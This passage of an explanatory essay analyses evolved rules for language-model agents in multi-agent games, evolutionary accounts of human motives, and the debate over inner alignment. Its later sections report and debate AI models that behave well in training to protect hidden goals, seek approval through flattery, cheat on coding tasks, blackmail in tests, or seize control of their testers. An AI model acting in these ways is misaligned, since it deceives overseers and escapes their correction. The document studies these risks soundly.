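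A follow-up, *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, May 2026), divided the six agents into two factions with separate rules and separate projects. It also enlarged the grid to 8 × 8, removed the Overseer, and counted only attacks on an agent's own side as conflict. The Blue faction kept the evolved rules from the first study, while the Red faction started with the hostile rules and evolved for 30 generations.

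At first, Red's fitness was its own score. It rose from 0.483 to a peak of 0.602, while Blue's stayed between 0.65 and 0.73. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (+0.09), although a real contest would produce a strong negative correlation. Red had given up sabotage and was building its own projects.

Suppose an attack lowers Red's score by 0.05 points, through lost time, and Blue's by 0.20. If Red's fitness is its own score, selection discourages the attack. If its fitness is Red's score minus Blue's, the attack raises it by 0.15. Kumar and colleagues adopted this second measure, which couples the fitness of the two factions. Conflict then became worthwhile, but Red still trailed Blue in every generation, by 0.27 on average, when Blue's rules were fixed. When both sides evolved, they ended up roughly level. Red did best, finishing 0.415 ahead, when it could observe all six agents and Blue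 could observe only its own three.

The game's design affected the results as much as the agents' written principles did. Kumar and colleagues set the success rate of attacks at 5% for a lone agent and 60% for an agent with an ally beside the target. Red's agents rarely managed to coordinate, and the team's average deficit grew to 0.66.

The follow-up also used a public goods game, in which players pay into a shared pot that grows and is then divided equally. Blue started as cooperators and Red as free-riders, and both finished with scores of about 0.78 out of a maximum of 0.8. Kumar and colleagues describe this as an arms race that settled at parity. But they defined the score so that a faction lost points for free-riding among its members and gained points for use of the pot, which rewarded Red for giving up free-riding whatever Blue did.

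### Why hostile rules turned productive

In another experiment on the grid, Red's only task was to hurt Blue, whose rules did not change. Its fitness was 1 minus Blue's score, and its five starting rules contained no productive work. Results depended on how many games each candidate played:

| Games per candidate | Generations | Best fitness | Final fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0.871 (generation 5) | 0.508 |
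| 2 | 60 | 0.917 (generation 23) | 0.516 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.873 (generation 18) | 0.825 |

In the 30-generation run with two games, the rule set grew from about six rules to eight or nine. Red's own score also rose, although nothing rewarded it, and Red was gathering and building again. A 20-line program that hunted the nearest opponent would have scored a perfect 1.0.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the drift to noisy scores together with the tendencies of the rewriting model. Suppose a hostile rule set has a true fitness of 0.85, a rewrite that adds a gathering rule has 0.75, and scores from single games vary by luck with a standard deviation of 0.2. The worse rule set then comes out ahead 31% of the time after two games each, 21% after five and 6% after 20. Noise therefore lets bad rewrites through, but it doesn't favour gathering over, say, a more foolish way of attacking. The direction of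 the drift has to come from the rewrites. If the model keeps adding productive rules to any rule set it receives, most of the bad rewrites that pass selection will be ones that add such rules.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analyse how noisy test scores affect self-improvement. In their model, every rewrite makes a system slightly worse, but the system keeps any rewrite that scores better on a fresh set of test questions. Its true performance then declines steadily, while its log records a gain at every accepted change. In their experiments with models that rewrote their own instructions, the first rewrite usually helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones did. Final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test questions, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256. However, true performance declined only in the exploratory runs, not in the pre-registered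 ones, so noisy selection doesn't always make a system worse.

The grid-world rules show a mild form of the same bias. The best set scored 0.577 in the two games used to select it but averaged 0.556 over ten games that included those two, so it must have averaged about 0.55 in the other eight. *Feedback Over Form* (2026), which evolved combinations of small coding models, also found that testing each candidate only once favoured lucky ones, and recommends averaging three to five tests. Another remedy may be to test candidates on shared, informative items, as *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) emphasises, which makes their scores comparable even if each one is rough.

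Experiments without selection provide evidence for the other cause. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite small programs for grid-world agents 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. A typical chain went through only about ten different program structures, compared with 143 when random mutation replaced parts of the program. One model stayed with a single structure, another produced up to 225, and similar-sounding prompts could give very different results.

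*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) followed the content of texts that models passed from one to the next, so it is more relevant to whether models prefer productive work than evidence that they prefer certain structures. The texts drifted towards typical levels of several properties, and the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. A similar pull could make hostile rules milder with each rewrite.

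Nobody has separated the two causes in the faction experiment itself. A direct test would have GPT-OSS-120B rewrite the hostile rules 30 times while a coin toss decides which version survives. If gathering rules still accumulate, the model's rewriting is causing the drift. The five-game result also comes from a single run of 30 generations. One of the two-game runs was still improving at generation 23, so drift with five games might take longer to begin.

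Hostile rules did not drift in the public goods game, even with two games per candidate. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the game offers few productive actions to drift towards. For nine generations of that run, however, the rewritten rules contained programming errors and both factions scored zero. Red's fitness was 1 minus Blue's score, so a crash would count as a perfect attack, which may be why the broken rules were selected.

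### When the game changes

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared evolved rules with rules that agents made for themselves. In the second case, agents began without rules, and every ten turns each could propose up to two amendments, which passed by majority vote. A third group played without rules throughout. The table shows average scores over ten games, on nearly the same scale as before:

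| Game | No rules | Rules by vote | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pot multiplied by 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Same rules, pot multiplied by 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Same rules, pot multiplied by 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules were the same in every game, whereas agents that voted made new rules in each one. In trading, where success depends on what the other party privately wants, the differences were too small to be significant.

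The grid-world rules were the seven from February in slightly longer wording, so they were probably carried over rather than discovered again. In this version, agents could send a message and act in the same turn. The evolved rules still raised productivity from 62% without rules to 92%, so saving turns on messages can't be their only advantage.

The public goods game provides the clearest test of transfer. Each player receives ten tokens per round, and the evolved rules require everyone to put in all ten. If the pot grows by half, six players who do this get 15 tokens each. If the pot shrinks by a quarter, they get 7.5 each and would have been better off keeping their ten. The evolved rules went from best to worst, because agents went on contributing. (Scores in different rows aren't comparable, since the yardstick for productivity shrinks with the multiplier.)

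A principle such as "do what leaves the group richest" would have led to the opposite action in the new game. But selection would not have favoured it over the simpler instruction while the multiplier stayed at 1.5, because both led to the same contributions. Evolving rules across several multipliers would give the principle an advantage. Niranjani and colleagues list settings for a search that scores each rule set in all three games, but the results they report come from rules evolved for one game at a time.

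The evolved public goods rules require players to spend a token on punishing anyone who contributed less than ten, while none of the 30 groups that voted proposed paying to punish. The groups preferred automatic penalties, which nothing in the game enforced. Niranjani and colleagues think this difference in punishment explains much of the difference in scores. Yet the recorded spending on punishment was zero in every public goods game. The threat may have been enough, or agents may have contributed because another rule told them to. Repeating the games without the punishment rule would show which.

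The February rules transferred better to the rival factions' larger grid, where they held their lead against 30 generations of hostile opponents. Deposits still earned points there, so the main instruction remained useful, but the rule about surviving the Overseer no longer had any purpose.

### What readable rules reveal

A reader can predict from the evolved rules when an agent will send a message, which Kumar and colleagues rightly count as an advantage over a neural network's weights. It is harder to tell from the rules what an agent values. An agent could deposit first because it cares about the shelter, because it wants to survive the Overseer or because it does whatever its prompt requires, and its behaviour in this game would be the same in each case.

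Words about motives are no more reliable. In the personalities Suzuki and Arita evolved, "caring" and "genuinely" were two of the five words most associated with successfully defecting against a cooperator. One such personality was "Prioritizes personal growth and recognition, genuinely caring for others' feelings." Selection acted on the points these players won, so kind words could spread as long as the moves Llama 2 derived from them scored well.

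Two different personalities can easily produce the same strategy, and Suzuki and Arita may have published an example. They print the same 16 moves for a player that "values collaboration for personal gain and growth" and for one that pursues personal success "at all costs". However, their text describes the second player as an almost constant defector, which doesn't fit those moves, so one of the entries may be a misprint.

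Changing the game can show more about agents' values than reading their rules. In the shrinking-pot test, agents with the evolved rules in their prompts contributed even though they had the information that this would make everyone poorer. Any value they placed on the group's wealth did not outweigh the instruction.

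## Human motives as a product of natural selection

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, yet hardly anyone tries to maximise the number of copies of their genes. People want food, sex, prestige, warmth, company and a nice view, and many use contraception to have sex without having children. According to *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023, and fell from three or four to two or fewer in the most industrialised regions. Rayo and Robson (2012) point out in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* that incomes rose as fertility fell, so poverty is an unlikely explanation.

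Inherited motives work much like the reward functions of the simulated animals. Genes make sweet food pleasant, but people have to learn which shops sell it.

### Why selection would produce motives

Genes can carry information only about conditions that have lasted for many generations. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) consider an animal that has to choose what to forage for and where. The places where each food grows change too fast for selection to have built in the whole routine, but the animal can see where the food is now. It can't easily see that a varied diet will keep it healthier for years, although many generations of its ancestors have in effect tested this. An animal that inherits a liking for several kinds of food and chooses where to look uses both kinds of information.

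Economists call an inherited scale of likes a utility function. They often compare nature to an employer who sets an employee's goals and lets them work out the details. This is only a metaphor, since animals with unhelpful likes simply leave fewer offspring.

Encoding a value for each option also takes less information than encoding a choice for every pair. Suppose an animal may have to choose between any two of 100 foods. A genome that specified the choice for each pair would need 4,950 entries, whereas one that gave each food a value would need only 100. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, uses this comparison to show how utility can simplify complex choices.

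In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) proves a stronger result for repeated choices between gambles with unknown odds. An individual can adapt to any odds with a simple rule of thumb if its utility function reflects how fast each outcome is expected to produce offspring. Conversely, any rule that is best for all possible odds must lead to the same choices as that utility function.

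None of this explains why animals value food and sex for their own sake, and not just as means to having offspring. One reason is that an individual has too few offspring to learn from. In Robson and Robalino's example, option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual that cares only about offspring tries each option once, then sticks with whichever produced more, or tosses a coin if they tie, so a third of the time it settles on B, the worse option.

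Such experimenters average (2/3 × 5/3) + (1/3 × 4/3) = 1.56 offspring from then on, while individuals born with a liking for A average 1.67. If both types start out equally common, those born liking A will outnumber the experimenters two to one after ten generations. Robson compares inherited likes to the scores that the chess computer Deep Blue gave to pieces and positions. Only winning mattered, but the computer couldn't calculate far enough ahead to determine which moves would win.

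Better reasoning would not entirely remove the need for such motives. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that a creature with a perfect understanding of the world would do best to care only about its number of descendants, but one that makes systematic mistakes will usually do better if it also values certain acts in themselves.

In their model, a creature decides whether to eat something. Its own estimate of how much eating will raise its chance of surviving to reproduce is δ, and the true figure is Δ. It values survival at 1 and the act of eating at *y*, so it eats if *y* + δ is above zero. Selection favours the *y* for which

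E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0

The creature should therefore be undecided exactly when eating makes no difference on average, given what it believes. For example, suppose that the true benefit averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. When the creature expects eating to lower its chance of survival by 10 percentage points, eating actually raises it by 5 points on average. A creature that cared only about survival would refuse to eat in this case. If *y* is 0.2, the creature refuses only when it expects to lose more than 20 points, which is when eating does lower its chance of survival on average.

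If its beliefs are a poorer guide, so that the true benefit averages 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best *y* rises to 1, and it eats however pessimistic its beliefs are. Samuelson and Swinkels think the urges to blink and cough are of this kind, because people hardly ever have reliable evidence that they should hold off for long.

The strength of a motive therefore depends on both how useful the act is and which mistakes the motive corrects. An animal that likes sex and knows how to get it needs no separate liking for courtship. Samuelson and Swinkels use the same idea to explain why cashews are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry. Our ancestors could judge fairly well whether a hunting trip was too dangerous, but they were bad at judging whether it was safe to leave food uneaten, since famine can follow many good years. A craving triggered by the sight of food makes people eat what is in front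 of them without also making them hunt recklessly.

Like the optimal reward framework for simulated learners, these models identify the motives that selection would favour, but they don't show how evolution produced them. Robson wrote in 2001 that nobody had yet given a definitive account of why people care about status. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios overlook several relevant ideas from other evolutionary research. Explaining altruistic motives also requires an account of who benefits from them, for example one in which similar individuals tend to meet each other.

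### Two motives with the same fitness

Selection acts on a motive only through its effects, mainly the behaviour it produces. In a hypothetical example, two kinds of animal choose between two foods. One kind wants sweetness, and the other wants energy, which it can recognise without error.

| Motive | Choice between ripe fruit (sweet, 50 units of energy) and leaves (not sweet, 10 units) | Choice between diet jelly (sweet, 0 units) and nuts (not sweet, 60 units) |
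|---|---|---|
| Wants sweetness | Fruit: 50 units | Jelly: 0 units |
| Wants energy | Fruit: 50 units | Nuts: 60 units |

While fruit and leaves are the only foods, both animals behave the same way and have the same fitness. Even strong, prolonged selection can't favour one motive over the other. When jelly and nuts appear, one animal starves and the other does better than before.

Rayo and Robson make the same assumption in their model, requiring only that an inherited utility function lead to the best action, since selection would not have done more. They also show that many different utility functions can meet a similar but stricter requirement if the world has more possible states than the individual has signals to distinguish them.

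If two motives have the same fitness, chance decides which one spreads. A motive shared by 30% of a population has a 30% chance of eventually taking over. Much the same is true if the motives very rarely lead to different choices. In a population of 1,000, a fitness difference well below 0.1% has little effect compared with chance.

A direct urge may also be easier to evolve than a motive to pass on genes. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, gives the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts because they have an urge to do so. A squirrel that hoarded nuts to pass on its genes would need a brain that could understand winter, hunger and mating, and its ancestors had to survive many winters without one. Similarly, linking a taste for sugar to an existing reward system takes fewer changes than building in a concept of nutrition.

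Selection can favour one motive over another once a new environment makes them lead to different numbers of offspring, as contraception does with the desire for sex and the desire for children. Suppose that 10% of people have a strong desire for children and average 2.5 per couple, while the rest average 1.5. If children always took after their parents in this, the first group's share would grow from 10% to 59% in five generations, or more than a century. Real desires depend heavily on upbringing and circumstances, so any such change would probably be slower.

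### The argument about trained AI

Yudkowsky has long used human motives as a warning about artificial intelligence. The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* asks why evolution made brains that would invent condoms instead of agents that care only about genetic fitness. In *AGI Ruin*, a list published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argues that training a system on even a very simple and exact objective doesn't make it pursue that objective, and cites humans as the one known case.

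In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the problem more generally. They called a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal a "mesa-optimiser", and they called the problem of making that goal match the training objective "inner alignment". They also described a system that behaves well during training because it expects this to protect a different goal.

The argument depends on six premises:

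1. Capable AI systems will have something like goals.
2. Training changes a system according to how well its behaviour scores, and doesn't directly measure what the system wants.
3. Different goals can lead to behaviour that scores equally well in training.
4. Which of these goals a system acquires depends on what training reaches most easily, and this may not be the goal its designers intended.
5. The difference will matter once the system is more capable or has new options, as the difference between sweetness and nutrition did after people invented junk food.
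6. The designers won't find and correct the difference in time.

Human evolution makes it plausible that intense selection for one thing can produce a creature that wants something else. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further in their book, calling an AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Their claim requires nearly all the goals that training could produce to be bad for people and attempts at correction to fail, and the history of one species can't establish either condition.

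Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with two goals that a chatbot might acquire, "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful". They consider both equally consistent with its training data, but this is true only when people recognise good help. When flattery fools them, the chatbot that seeks approval scores higher, so training favours the wrong goal. The fault is in the score, as it was when it rewarded Sims's creatures for falling over, and more careful ratings would help. When the ratings are right and both goals earn the same score, more careful ratings of the same answers can't distinguish between the goals. The designers would need new situations in which the two goals lead to different answers.

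### Shaping a genome or a whole network

AI companies mostly train their models by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each of a network's parameters would affect its score, then adjusts them all at once. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this makes evolution a poor guide. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent directly changes every connection that determines what a model does.

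Barnett and colleagues think learning within a human life is a better comparison. Children who grow up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely come to think so too, so in this case people do get the values they train for.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a language model has room for far more information than the human genome. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they put the genome at about 750 megabytes. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a model they mention, would take up about a thousand times as much space at two bytes each. But they think this difference makes training less likely to produce real kindness. They argue that our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and because the genome had so little room, the simplest way for evolution to make them look like good friends was often to make them good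 friends. A language model has room to store a huge number of friendly ways to talk, so it might not need to care about anyone to seem friendly.

Neither side has shown which goals gradient descent tends to produce. More control over a network lets training fit its behaviour more closely to the score, but doesn't determine which goal it learns when two goals score equally well. If a network already gets full marks for choosing fruit over leaves, the gradient is zero whether its goal is sweetness or energy. Similarly, in the moneylending example, someone who thinks charging interest is wrong and someone who only fears the neighbours' disapproval will behave differently only when nobody is watching.

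Children usually learn from several kinds of evidence. They hear reasons, see how others react in many situations, and watch what adults do in private. Training a model on equally varied cases would rule out more unintended goals, and gradient descent can use far more cases than selection on a genome can.

### Whether modern people are a new training run

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) objects to treating the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. The brain of a person born today does all its learning in the modern world, from modern food and company, so ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs. Their different behaviour therefore doesn't show that a trained system changes its behaviour when its surroundings change.

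This is right about behaviour that people learn, but both runs use roughly the same inherited rewards. A child who learns to like ice cream is learning from a response to sugar and fat that evolved long before ice cream existed. The example is therefore good evidence about how an old reward function works in a new environment, but much weaker evidence about a language model that has finished training.

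Pope mainly argues against the "sharp left turn", a predicted jump in AI abilities that would outpace safety methods. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, while natural selection takes a single step. Most of that learning used to be lost when people died, until culture let them pass more of it on, and human abilities grew enormously. To repeat this, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective does not include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Pope considers this an absurd way to build AI and concludes that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress.

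*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls that conclusion a leap, because explaining one historical case doesn't make it useless as evidence about others. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes Pope's account of the history, in which everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Even if Pope is right about the jump in abilities, gradient descent could still produce unintended goals without one, because several goals can earn the same training score.

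### Designers who can choose and correct

Unlike evolution, AI training has a designer. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a forum reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares AI training to dog breeding, in which breeders choose both the surroundings and the behaviour they reward. Dogs have evolved alongside people for about ten thousand years, and many breeds hardly ever attack humans unprompted.

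In this comparison, it doesn't matter that dogs have no wish to maximise their breeding success, because breeders never needed them to. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* makes a similar point about AI, that a training score is a tool for shaping a system and the system doesn't have to care about the score. The thirsty simulated animal whose reward differed from its fitness is an example. A mismatch between score and motive is therefore a problem only if the motive leads to something the designers don't want.

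Dogs also show why breeding offers only limited reassurance. The same post acknowledges that a superintelligent dog might replace humans with better owners. Ordinary dogs can't do this, so breeders have never had a chance to select against it.

Another reply is that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to link their motives to, whereas a language model can describe in detail what its developers intend, so training could link its motives to that. The post on selective breeding accepts that this understanding is not enough, because a model can know an intention without acting on it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Deep Differences*, noting that you can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk.

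The disagreement about correction is mainly about whether problems will appear early enough to fix. Barnett and colleagues note that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and fixed them in later versions. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that people could solve all these difficulties with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he fears that some problem will first appear in a system too powerful to correct. Barnett and colleagues reply that many systems will be neither helpless nor unstoppable, like Microsoft today, which leaves time to find problems and adjust.

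Neither outcome is guaranteed. In the example with the two foods, a single test with diet jelly would reveal the difference, but no number of tests with fruit and leaves would. Gradual progress helps only if designers test the right options while they can still change the system. Some options, such as taking control of the company that runs the tests, are hard to fake convincingly.

### What counts as evidence

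The two sides also interpret the behaviour of existing models differently. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of strange motives in six kinds of incident, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all familiar human failings and are rare among the millions of conversations people have with AI every day.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't find polite conversations with AI models reassuring, because developers trained the models to be polite. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade biscuits plans to poison the office. They argue that the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of bad intentions.

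They are right that behaviour can't support a theory that is compatible with any behaviour. But polite answers don't support the optimistic theory much either if good and bad goals both predict them. We trust the colleague partly because we know a great deal about people in general. Models learned from human writing, so we have reason to expect some resemblance to people, but how far it extends to their goals is in dispute. We would learn more from experiments in which good and bad goals predict different actions than from counting ordinary conversations.

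Another reply is that human evolution wasn't a failure. *Evolution Solved Alignment* points out that intelligence enormously increased the number of human genes. It argues that if intelligent species often turned against their own reproduction, we should find traces of extinct civilisations built by other animals. But we don't know of any other species that came close to building a civilisation, so the absence of such traces is weak evidence of how often intelligent species do this.

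*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* examines human motives by asking whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Almost everybody would presumably refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares, in their page on wanting children, imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery that prevents every illness. They expect most parents would eventually accept it if it proved safe.

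These thought experiments support the claim that people don't value their genes as such, and the growth of the human population doesn't contradict it. That growth still matters to AI developers, because a system that doesn't share its designers' exact goal may do what they want for a very long time, just as people successfully spread their genes for most of their history without valuing them as such.

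### Systems whose reward functions really evolved

Barnett and colleagues concede that when a designer trains a meta-algorithm that in turn trains a network, it would be no surprise if the network's quirks were hard to predict from the outer objective. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated animals came close to this arrangement because they inherited four reward weights but had to learn all their behaviour.

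Several of the premises hold for these animals by design. Learning gives them something like goals, selection acts only on the results of their behaviour, and different combinations of weights can have similar fitness. Pope's point about separate training runs also applies to them, but it doesn't weaken the argument, because newborns placed in a different world would learn new behaviour there, but still from the old reward function.

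They also meet two of Pope's three conditions, since their reward weights started near zero without reference to what people want, and nobody supervised their learning. They fall far short of the third condition, an extreme imbalance between learning and selection. Kanagawa and Doya's prey had about 20,000 steps of experience per generation, about 60,000 times fewer than the updates Pope estimates for a human brain.

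The premise about growing abilities is mostly untested. These animals never became intelligent enough to invent an equivalent of contraception, and nobody gave them new ways to get their rewards without doing what helps them survive. An experimenter could test the premise by taking prey that have evolved to like predators, adding harmless decoys that look like predators, and checking whether the prey starve beside the decoys.

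The premise that designers won't notice a problem is weakest here, because four weights are easy to read and change, and newborn animals are easy to test in new worlds. Reading the weights is not enough to predict behaviour, but repeated tests can partly make up for this.

Evolutionary methods don't always produce this situation. The evolution strategies that trained language models changed every weight in the network, and the network contained no separate learner. In that respect they resemble gradient descent more than natural selection, and the objection about the narrow human genome applies to them too. Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma players inherited a table of moves and learned no goals.

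Designers of evolved rewards can also limit which motives may appear. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) describe biological drives more as limits to stay within, such as a safe body temperature, than as quantities to maximise. They argue that a single reward can't always represent a goal such as gathering food while keeping danger below a certain level. A designer could therefore let the reward for food evolve but set the limit on danger separately. The designers of the Capture the Flag agents set a different kind of limit by fixing the sign of each reward.
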